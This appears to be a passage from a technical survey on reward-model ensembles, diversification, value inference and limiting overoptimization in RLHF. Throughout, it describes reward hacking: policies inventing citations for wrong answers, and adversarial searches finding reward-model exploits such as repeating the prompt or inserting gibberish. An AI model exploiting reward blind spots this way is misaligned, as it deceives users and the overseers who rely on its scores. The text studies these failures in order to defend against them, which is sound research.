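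One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the classes divided into two groups of five. The true grouping had an agreement score of 0.83, and random labels scored 0.63. The hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they were about as natural for the network as the true grouping, but they were right on only 60.1 and 57.3 percent of balanced test images. The network's biases had kept both methods away from arbitrary labellings without leading them to the intended one. Useful diversification needs a learner whose biases favour the true rule, or unlabelled data that help separate it from the others.

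### When unlabelled data can separate two rules

Benoit and colleagues describe unlabelled data by their *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the spurious rule gives the right label. For cows and camels, the ratio is 1 if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and 0 if every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. If there are equal numbers of each animal, a ratio of 0.5 means the background gives no information about which animal is in the picture.

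A proof using points in a square shows that D-BAT and DivDis need different pools of unlabeled data. The true rule separates left from right, the spurious rule separates top from bottom, and the training points come only from the two quarters of the square where the rules agree. The first classifier learns the spurious rule. D-BAT then finds the true rule if the two rules disagree on every point in the pool (a ratio of 0). If they disagree on only half the points (a ratio of 0.5), its second classifier is the exact reverse of the spurious rule, which gets every training label wrong.

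The sequential version of DivDis finds the true rule at 0.5, but at 0 its second classifier is a diagonal line halfway between the two rules. From the formula that Benoit and colleagues give for the angle of this line, its error over the whole square at ratio $r$ is

$$\frac{1-2r}{4(1-r)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le r \le 0.5.$$

The error is 25 percent at $r = 0$, about 17 percent at $r = 0.25$ and zero at $r = 0.5$.

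Neither method can work at a ratio of 1, because the spurious rule then gives the right label for every unlabelled input and so agrees with the true rule on all of them. Both losses penalize the true rule for this agreement, and a head can only reduce the penalty by moving away from the true rule.

Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points on images that join a digit to a vehicle when the ratio didn't suit the method. Adjusting the weight of the diversification loss or the number of hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA, the portraits labelled by hair colour. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

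| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Choosing the less suitable of the first two ratios lowered each method's score by less than 2 points, while using a pool that never separated the features lowered it by 10 points or more. So on realistic images, having some inputs that separate the features may matter more than choosing the right loss. A developer needs to know the spurious rule and some true labels to calculate the ratio, but a small labelled sample would give an estimate for a rule the developer already suspects.

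### Inputs that an optimizer creates

An optimizer can reach inputs that were absent from the data on which the members learned to disagree. Suppose a developer trains reward models to judge answers to science questions, and the starting policy's accurate answers are exactly the ones that cite papers. This pool has a spurious ratio of 1, so diversification cannot separate accuracy from citations. A policy that optimizes the reward may then learn to invent citations for inaccurate answers. The pool contained no inaccurate answers with citations, so every member may overrate them.

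The developer can collect the policy's new answers and diversify again. Many high-scoring answers would now have citations but be wrong, so the new pool would contain the conflicts that D-BAT needs. This is a reasonable repair if the bad answers never leave the training run, but it comes too late for an agent whose first bad action does lasting harm. Further optimization may also find another feature that the new pool doesn't separate from quality.

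### Changing the network or adding members

Where the unlabelled data can't separate two rules, the result depends on which rule the network learns more easily. Benoit and colleagues tested D-BAT and DivDis with many combinations of architecture and pretraining on two datasets. One was the version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always match during training. The other was Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object. They trained on its product photographs and clip art and tested on its ordinary photographs.

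Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide, since the network that did best on ImageNet did badly in every case.

Adding more hypotheses did not close the gap. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, the best D-BAT member had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 percent at every ensemble size from two to five. D-BAT trains its members one after another, so the third, fourth and fifth were probably no better than the better of the first two. For DivDis, the same measure stayed between 48.4 and 51.7 percent, and performance dropped with many more heads, up to 64.

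If each new member independently has a probability $s$ of learning the right rule, the probability that all $K$ members miss it is $(1-s)^K$. With $s = 0.1$, 29 members are enough to bring this below 5 percent. With $s = 0.01$, it takes 299, and if the training method never finds the right rule, no number is enough. For the 32 ordinary networks that all relied on the digit in the four-block images, $s$ was probably close to zero.

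In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues reversed the ranking of two architectures by changing only the unlabelled data. The architectures were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and ResNet18, which detects local patterns across an image. They chose two rules for labelling CIFAR-10 images, one that the MLP learned more easily and one that ResNet18 learned more easily. Then they kept only the training images on which both rules gave the true label. The table shows D-BAT's test accuracy in percent with two different pools of unlabelled data.

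| Unlabelled pool | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's rule is always wrong, ResNet18's is right half the time | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| ResNet18's rule is always wrong, the MLP's is right half the time | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT's first network learns the rule that suits its architecture, and its second network is trained to disagree with the first on the unlabelled images. With two classes, the second network is always right on those images if the first is always wrong, but it is right only half the time if the first is right half the time. Neither architecture is better in general, and a developer can't tell from the labelled data which one to use. Benoit and colleagues suggest that future methods could give each hypothesis a different architecture or pretraining. In this experiment, running D-BAT with both architectures would have found a good hypothesis in either pool, though the developer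 would still have needed some labels to identify it.

### Inferring values from behaviour

The examples so far have involved rules for labelling pictures. Human values raise a further difficulty, because even complete knowledge of what a person does may not reveal what that person wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that people choose the best action apart from random errors, but real people also make systematic errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a system can infer if it doesn't know how rational the person is.

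They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. If someone always orders cake and never salad, at least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward | Predicted order | What a system that maximized the reward would serve |
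|---|---|---|---|
| picks the best option | prefers cake | cake | cake |
| picks the worst option | prefers salad | cake | salad |
| orders cake whatever the reward | values nothing | cake | anything |

Watching the person place more orders can't distinguish these pairs, because they always make the same prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any pattern of behaviour when paired with some planner. The proof needs only the planner in the last row, which ignores the reward. They also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

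Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Any program for a pair that fits can also produce the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into a pair like the one in the last row. A different short addition produces a pair in which the person's only desire is to do exactly what they already do, and the planner always satisfies it. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

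Reversing a pair also adds very little. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits whenever $(p, R)$ does, although its reward is the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair would have to specify people's biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple method for separating biases from goals.

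Critics object that none of this shows that the reasonable pair is more complex than the simplest program for the behaviour. If people's actions come from something like goals and biases, the shortest program might have to describe those goals and biases anyway. Similarly, the laws of physics contain more information than a list of past events, because they also cover what would have happened under other conditions, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

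The objection weakens the conjecture but doesn't rule out the reversed pair. A preference for short programs might make that pair less probable, by a factor of 32 if the extra minus signs took five bits, but no behaviour could change those odds. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that always make the same predictions. Their relative probability never changes and doesn't matter for making predictions. For a system that acts on what it thinks people want, however, the odds matter a great deal, because opposite rewards lead to opposite actions.

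### The assumptions that make caution useful

Full coverage would be a problem for a cautious system here. If an ensemble contains both $R$ and $-R$, the minimum rule scores every option $x$ at

$$\min\big(R(x), -R(x)\big) = -|R(x)| \le 0.$$

The best options are those that both members value at zero, such as doing nothing, so the system avoids every harm but also every benefit. To be useful, it has to leave out some hypotheses that fit the data perfectly.

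Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that justify leaving hypotheses out *normative assumptions*. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share many of these assumptions.

One such assumption, in the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the response they value more at least half the time. This rules out the reversed reward. The model also treats any consistent tendency in people's choices as part of what they value. If annotators choose confident answers because confidence misleads them, every member trained this way can learn to reward confidence, so an assumption that makes caution useful can also create a blind spot.

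How much a system can learn from behaviour depends on what it assumes about how people make decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses which reward functions are consistent with observed behaviour under different models of how people weigh the future. These models include hyperbolic discounting, in which people are most impatient about short delays.

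*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks to zero, the observer can identify the preferred action in each situation and nothing more. The stronger assumption of *Boltzmann rationality*, that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, lets the observer estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visited each situation. But this assumption is less realistic, because people would need to know the exact value of every action to behave this way.

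In practice, a few assumptions might be enough for a system to learn human preferences. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a developer labels a few examples of preferences and biases to give the system a rough idea of the difference. The system can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and other writing, because it can tell when a text is evidence about preferences.

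In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a system to learn the boundary between them from a few examples. Armstrong argues that anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, has nearly the same form as a taste for one food over another, and little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The system would make mistakes in cases the labels didn't cover, and more intelligence would not help if the categories are poorly defined.

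A commenter suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often act more impatiently than they approve of, so a difference between the two may reveal a bias. The comparison could let a system make fewer assumptions, but a bias that affects both actions and approval would still look like a preference.

### Concepts that pretraining makes easy

Large language models have since been trained on much of the writing that Armstrong had in mind, which is the main reason for optimism about coverage. A small dataset may contain only cows on grass, but a large collection of ordinary photographs also contains cows on beaches and grass without cows. A network pretrained on such a collection has probably learned separate features for cows and grass, so a rule based on the animal is easy to find. The same could be true of any concept that people often use and write about. If the right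 concept is among the first few that a network would learn, a small ensemble may be enough to include it.

The results on Waterbirds support this. Benoit and colleagues found that, without pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 25.3 percent for D-BAT and 28.9 percent for DivDis. With ensembles of two, even the second-best pretrained networks reached 57.1 percent for D-BAT and 49.4 percent for DivDis. The networks may also have differed in architecture, so pretraining may not explain all of the gain.

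*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives stronger evidence about language models. Its method trains a model only on labels the model generated itself. On a task that pretrained models do much better than people, the method reached 80 percent accuracy, the same as training on the true labels, while people reached about 60 percent. The model already had the right concept, so the method only had to bring it out.

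In the same study, researchers also imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The method failed because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Labels from the user could have revealed this preference. Pretraining can make widely shared concepts easy to find, but it helps less with preferences unique to one person.

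Developers may also be able to improve a learner's biases directly. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned vision-language models on varied cases in which a spurious feature leads to the wrong answer. The models then did better on spurious features that were not in the training set. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell, but adding ordinary images to the training set recovered much of the loss.

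In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), reward models for tasks that combine images and text learned shortcuts that used only the text. These shortcuts worked well on familiar data but failed on other datasets. A training method designed to counter them raised average accuracy from 68.1 to 78.5 percent in six unfamiliar settings, but its designers had to know what kind of shortcut to look for. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that standard training favours a spurious shortcut in an idealized task where the true label depends on whether two features match.

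Pretraining can also give reward models values that nobody chose. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons.

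The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

More data reduced the difference but did not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, and it took about 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together. Models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another pair of Llama and Gemma models differed clearly even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

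The experiment shows that pretraining can determine a preference that the comparisons leave open, although neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the wrong answer. The members of an ensemble built on one language model would have shared that model's preference and disagreed little about it, while a mixture of Llama and Gemma models would have revealed the difference.

A mixture is less likely to help with a concept that all pretrained models learn easily. A language model probably learns "what a human judge would approve of" as easily as "what is good for the user", and the first concept fits the judges' labels at least as well. If both are easy to learn, diversification has a fair chance of producing a member for each, but mistaken labels would then favour the member that predicts approval, just as wrong records favour a theory of recorded harm.

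## Combining the scores and limiting the search

Neither diversification nor pretraining guarantees that an ensemble includes the right hypothesis, so a developer has to plan for errors that every member makes. The developer also has to decide how to combine the members' scores and how hard to optimize the combined score. The combination rule mostly affects errors that only some members make. Limiting the optimization also helps against errors that all members make, but it gives up some real improvement.

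### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. Imagine an opponent who wants a response to look as bad as possible and can give some members' scores more weight than others. The opponent pays a price for this: $b$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The lowest total of weighted score and price is

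$$\tilde r = -b \,\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-r_m/b}\Big).$$

When $b$ is very large, the penalty for changing the weights stops the opponent from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. When $b$ is close to zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, if the scores are roughly Gaussian, $\tilde r$ is close to $\bar r - s^2/(2b)$. This is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$.

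In the earlier example, one member scores a poor response 4 and the other four score it 0.5. With $b = 1$, the formula gives 0.72, between the minimum of 0.5 and the mean of 1.2. The variance penalty gives 0.22, which is lower than any member's score, because scores with one large outlier are far from Gaussian. A developer's choice among these rules therefore determines how much to distrust the members that give high scores. As before, the choice makes no difference when the members are unanimous.

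Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $b$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so that the developer has one fewer number to tune. But this can give a very strong penalty. With a KL weight of 0.01, $\lambda$ is 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 in some runs with the same KL weight. $b$ and the KL weight serve different purposes, and Hahami and colleagues accept that they need not be equal.

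Small ensembles also measure variance poorly. With five members and Gaussian scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of $\sqrt{2/(5-1)}$, or about 71 percent. Reducing this to 25 percent would take 33 members. A penalty based on five scores is therefore very noisy for any single response, even if the members' errors are independent.

### Experiments that favoured caution

The most encouraging results for cautious rules come from Coste and colleagues. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on those labels. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initial values of the final layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, they also reversed 25 percent of the labels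 at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

The first experiments used best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. With noisy labels and an ensemble that used the mean, the true quality of the selected response eventually fell while the learned score kept rising, a pattern called *overoptimization*. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final quality by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones.

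In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The variance penalty also limited the variance among the members, as intended. With noisy labels, this variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20 percent under the variance penalty.

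This setup suits ensembles in two ways. The model that wrote the labels was also the final judge, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. Labels were reversed at random, so the errors didn't consistently favour any feature, such as length or confidence. Human annotators, by contrast, can all make the same mistake, and every ensemble member can then learn it. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found exploits that survived ensembling.

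Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained ensembles of five LoRA adjustments to one language model. They added a term to the training objective that favors adjustments in different directions. A summarization policy trained on the mean score still overoptimized. When they subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, disagreement stayed within a limited range and the overoptimization disappeared.

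The penalized policy scored lower with the ensemble but higher with the larger model that served as the judge. A good penalty should have this effect, because the unpenalized policy's extra score did not reflect real quality. In the summarization task, however, the judge had again written the labels. Zhai and colleagues used human labels in a second task, question answering, and the penalized policy again scored higher than an ordinary one. The judge for that task had learned partly from the same collection of human preferences, so it could have shared some of the reward models' biases.

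Zhai and colleagues note that their penalty may be too strong for good responses that differ only slightly from the training data, because it lowers the score of any response the members disagree on, whatever its quality.

### Uncertainty from a single model

A developer can also estimate uncertainty without training several models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, train one reward model with LoRA and then ask how far its weights could move before it fitted the comparisons noticeably worse. The training data fix some combinations of weights tightly and others hardly at all. The *Laplace approximation* represents this as a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If $g(x,y)$ lists how much the score of a response changes with each weight, the variance of that score is

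$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\, g(x,y).$$

A response's score has a high variance $\Lambda$ if it depends on weights that the comparisons constrain only weakly. The developer then subtracts a multiple of $\Lambda$ or of its square root from the score.

In best-of-K tests modelled on those of Coste and colleagues, the penalty grew with the number of candidates and reduced overoptimization. Applying the method to each member of an ensemble worked better than using the ensemble alone. This gain makes sense because separately trained members can reach different solutions, while the Laplace approximation covers only small changes around each one.

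Yang and colleagues want uncertainty to increase with distance from the training data, where the model has less evidence. If it doesn't, an optimizer can move to unfamiliar responses without a larger penalty. This can happen when the network represents an unfamiliar response in almost the same way as a familiar one. The list $g$ is then almost the same for both, and so is the variance, even if a person would find the responses very different.

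Even uncertainty that does grow with distance may grow too slowly. Return to the five reward models that add between 0.08 and 0.12 points per standard deviation of length. Their mean adds $0.1\ell$ and their variance is $0.0002\,\ell^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance penalty gives

$$0.1\,\ell - 0.0002\,\ell^2,$$

which keeps rising until a response is 250 standard deviations longer than average. The penalty does eventually beat the reward, but only at a length that no policy would reach. A Bayesian model trained on the same comparisons could be just as sure that length deserves a reward.

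Eisenstein and colleagues make a related objection to methods that calculate a set of plausible rewards and optimize the worst one. The set reflects the limited number of comparisons but not the limits of the features learned in pretraining. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ensemble and Bayesian methods on standard measures of accuracy and calibration, and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Much of the earlier work started from general language models and could have done better with models already tuned to judge responses.

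### Searching for disagreement

A developer can also search for disagreement and use the results as training data, instead of penalizing it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, do this with a method called Adv-RM. They first checked whether disagreement between two reward models with different seeds tracks quality, as judged by a larger reward model. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, disagreement barely tracked quality, with a correlation of −0.05. On responses from a policy trained to make the models disagree, the correlation was −0.70.

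A disagreement penalty would therefore mostly add noise to the ranking of ordinary responses, as in the earlier calculation with Gaussian errors. Very high disagreement is more informative, but the strong correlation comes from an unusual sample. The search was for responses that one model scored highly and the other scored very low, and a very low score from a reasonable model is itself evidence of poor quality.

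The search trains a policy to maximize

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y),$$

as long as $r_1$, the score from the model under attack, stays above the average for ordinary responses. Here $\lambda$ is a weight of about 10 on the second model's score. Against three leading public reward models, people agreed in 79 to 100 percent of cases that the response the model preferred was the worse one. One of these models gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

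Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 new comparisons to the training data. Each one pairs a response from the search with an ordinary response that scored above average, and marks the ordinary one as better. No person has to label these pairs. They train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search against it. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. The process took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

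This search can't find a unanimous error, because a high score from the second model lowers the objective. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and both models give a bad response a score of 2. The objective is then $2 - 20 = -18$. If the first model gives a different bad response 2 and the second gives it −2, the objective is $2 + 20 = 22$. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a bad response when all the reward models rate it highly. When the search stops succeeding, the developer knows only that it can no longer find responses that the first model scores high and the second scores low.

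### How much error a search can exploit

The number of candidates matters because a larger search has more chances to find a response that the ensemble badly overrates. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect for best-of-K selection with the mean score. Let $z_k$ be the error of the mean score on candidate $k$, and let the *overstatement* be this error for the candidate that wins. The overstatement can't be larger than the largest of the $K$ errors. Assume that the errors average zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$. Then for any $t > 0$,

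$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2 v \log K}.$$

If each member's error has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

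$$v = \sigma_e^2\left(\frac{1}{M} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\rho\right).$$

The table gives the bound for $\sigma_e = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

| Candidates | One member | Four members | Infinitely many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 2.63 |

Four ensemble members achieve most of the possible reduction. An infinitely large ensemble that searches $K$ candidates has the same bound as a single reward model that searches $K^\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, for example, an infinite ensemble searching 1,024 candidates has the same bound as one model searching 32. If $\rho$ is close to 1, adding members hardly helps, so a developer needs to estimate $\rho$ before deciding how many to train.

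The bound is usually larger than the actual overstatement, because the winning candidate tends to be good as well as overrated. If true quality is also Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overstatement with four members and 32 candidates is about 1.0, roughly half the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. They also prove that, on average, the selected response is worse than the best candidate by at most twice the bound.

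The assumption about tails matters most for blind spots. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes every member overrate it by 10 points, and the scores are otherwise accurate. The variance of this error is about 0.1. Using 0.1 for $v$ gives a bound of 0.83 for 32 candidates and 1.18 for 1,024. With 32 candidates, the trick appears about 3 percent of the time, so the expected overstatement is at most about 0.3 and the bound holds. With 1,024 candidates, it appears 64 percent of the time. If a response containing the trick is always selected when there is one, the expected overstatement is about 6.4, more than five times the supposed bound.

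The theorem is still correct, because an error this rare and large doesn't have Gaussian tails with variance 0.1. The smallest $v$ that satisfies the theorem's assumption is about 7.2. But a developer who measured the variance on a few hundred ordinary responses might never see the trick.

The bound also covers only averages with fixed weights, so it doesn't apply to the minimum or to a disagreement penalty. It still holds if the candidates depend on one another, and even if the search reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and keep the same tails after each reaction. Reinforcement learning can easily break this condition by moving the policy to responses on which the members were never accurate. Any constant offset in the scores for a prompt must be added to the bound.

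### No clear winner among the rules

Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining scores in their test of five reward models on school mathematics. The test covered all 31 possible ensembles, counting each model alone as one. The table shows the results for the ensemble of all five on 120 test problems. A perfect selector would have chosen a correct answer for 44 of them.

| Rule | Correct answers selected |
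|---|---|
| Best single model | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared causes of error | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize the variance of the error | 13 |

The three rules at the bottom beat the mean by a single problem, which could easily be chance. The full ensemble did reduce score inflation, overstating its selections by 0.107 less than the average single model did, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 (95 percent interval 0.080 to 0.139). This reduction is larger than the modest gain in correct answers, so an ensemble can reduce score inflation without making the choices much better.

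The audit is too narrow to show that the rules are equally good. Correct answers were scarce, and it covered only one task and stopped at 32 candidates. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules helped most with far more candidates. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to exclude anything. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

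A developer who has some true quality labels can use them to choose the weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) fits a weight for each reward model, and one for the starting policy's probabilities, to a small set of labeled responses. The weights can be negative, so the method can reverse the scores of a reward model that tends to rate worse answers higher. The method improved robustness to reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics.

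Correlated errors limit this method too. In a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose each model alone is right 84 percent of the time and the correlation between models is 0.5. Four models with the best weights would then be right 90 percent of the time, and infinitely many only 92 percent. The labels can correct a shared error only if that error occurs among the labelled responses.

### Staying close to the starting policy

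Limiting the search can protect against errors that no rule for combining scores detects. Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's responses falls in a blind spot. Best-of-32 selection can return such a response only if one appears among the 32 candidates, so the probability is at most 32 in a million, even if every member gives the blind spot the highest possible score. The same limit makes equally rare excellent responses just as hard to reach.

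A KL penalty is a weaker protection than it may seem, because it limits the average change in the policy but allows a very large change in one small region. By the usual formula, $\log K - (K-1)/K$, best-of-32 selection has a KL divergence of about 2.5. A trained policy with the same divergence could put about 22 percent of its responses in that one-in-a-million blind spot, if it changed nothing else.

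Whether a policy does this depends on the reward and on the KL weight $\tau$, through the factor $e^{r/\tau}$ in the formula for the best policy. At $\tau = 0.03$, a blind spot that scores 0.41 points above everything else would account for half the policy's responses. At $\tau = 0.5$, it would need a lead of 6.9 points. A larger weight gives much better protection, but it also shrinks the reward for real improvements, which is why a weight of 0.2 hurt performance so much for the single reward models of Coste and colleagues.

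Zhai and colleagues point out another weakness of the penalty. During training, the deduction for each sampled response depends on how much more likely the response has become since the start. If the policy samples a bad response that still has a low probability, the deduction can be small or even negative, and an overconfident reward model can then reinforce the response. They therefore also use a disagreement penalty, although it helps only if the members disagree about that response.

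Caution in one stage of training may also fail to carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that learned first from fixed data and then from the scores of a reward-model ensemble. Keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second. A developer who continues training therefore has to recheck the limits at each stage.

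### Stopping, falling back and asking

Stopping early adds little work, but the developer has to know when to stop. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a policy trained on a conventional reward model was best after about 50 steps, but its learned score did not show this. Rising disagreement can be a warning if the members are starting to make different errors. If they are all making the same error, only an outside measure of quality will show the decline. A developer without one has to stop well before problems seem likely and accept a policy that could have been better.

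Falling back to a familiar option works when the system has an option whose value is well known. In the three-option example, the blind spot scored only 2 points more than the familiar option, so a system that demanded a lead of 3 points would have chosen safely. Afrin and Shihab's theory suggests how large the required lead should be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the overstatement is no more than

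$$\sqrt{2 v \log(K/\delta)},$$

apart from any constant offset. For four members with $\sigma_e = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and with $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2.8 for 32 candidates and 3.5 for 1,024. A system that switches only when the lead exceeds this margin will rarely switch to something worse, if the assumption about tails holds. It will also reject every new option whose real advantage is too small to clear the margin, and a bigger search makes it reject more of them.

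A person can catch a unanimous error, but only if the system shows them responses on which the members agree. Reviewing only the winning response for each prompt takes one judgement instead of $K$ and focuses the review on the responses that the search has favoured most. This is practical for a few important decisions but too slow for every response in a training run, so a developer can review only a sample of those. Even a small sample may be worth the effort, as Rentschler and Roberts found when they supplied true answers for 1 percent of their problems.

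If people wrongly prefer confident answers, a reviewer may approve the same response that every reward model overrates, and adding more reviewers may not help. Such cases need a check that doesn't depend on the same judgement, such as running the code or testing the result. Until one exists, the developer can only keep the search small.

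## Measuring the errors that members share

How far a developer can safely optimize an ensemble's score depends on how much error its members share. The scores can't supply this figure, because they stay the same if the true values fall and every member's error rises by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove this limit in a general form. Take any function $h$ that averages zero over the responses, add it to the true value $v$ and subtract it from every member's error $e_m$:

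$$r_m(x) = \big(v(x) + h(x)\big) + \big(e_m(x) - h(x)\big).$$

The shared error has changed by $h$, which could be almost anything, but no score has changed.

Suppose five reward models all add 0.1 points to a summary's score for each standard deviation of length. This is correct if people value length that much, but if people don't care about length, all five models overrate long summaries. The scores are identical in both cases. The CARE method is meant to distinguish such cases by assuming a particular form for the errors, so its results are only as accurate as that assumption.

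### Noise in the outside measure

An *anchor* is a measure of true quality from outside the ensemble, such as a human rating, an answer key or a separate reward model. Most anchors are noisy. If an anchor gives the value $v + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its error, subtracting it from a member's score $v + e_m$ leaves $e_m - \eta$. The same $\eta$ enters every member's measured error, so noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

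Afrin and Shihab simulated four members whose errors had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The error of the members' mean has a true variance of 0.625. When they measured that error against an anchor whose noise also had a variance of 1, they got a variance of 1.626. A developer who trusted that anchor would estimate the correlation between members at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

A second anchor can remove this distortion. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the ensemble's mean, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the two anchors. The developer measures the ensemble's error against each anchor separately and multiplies the two results. If all the errors average zero and the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, then

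$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e),$$

because every term that contains $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$ averages out. In the simulation, this estimate was 0.623.

Independent anchors are hard to get in practice. If both anchors repeat a fraction $a$ of the members' shared error $c$, as two reward models trained on similar data might, the formula counts only $(1-a)^2$ of the variance of $c$. If the anchors repeat half of the shared error, the formula misses three quarters of its variance, and if they repeat all of it, the ensemble appears to have no shared error. But anchors that share an error only with each other make the members look worse than they are.

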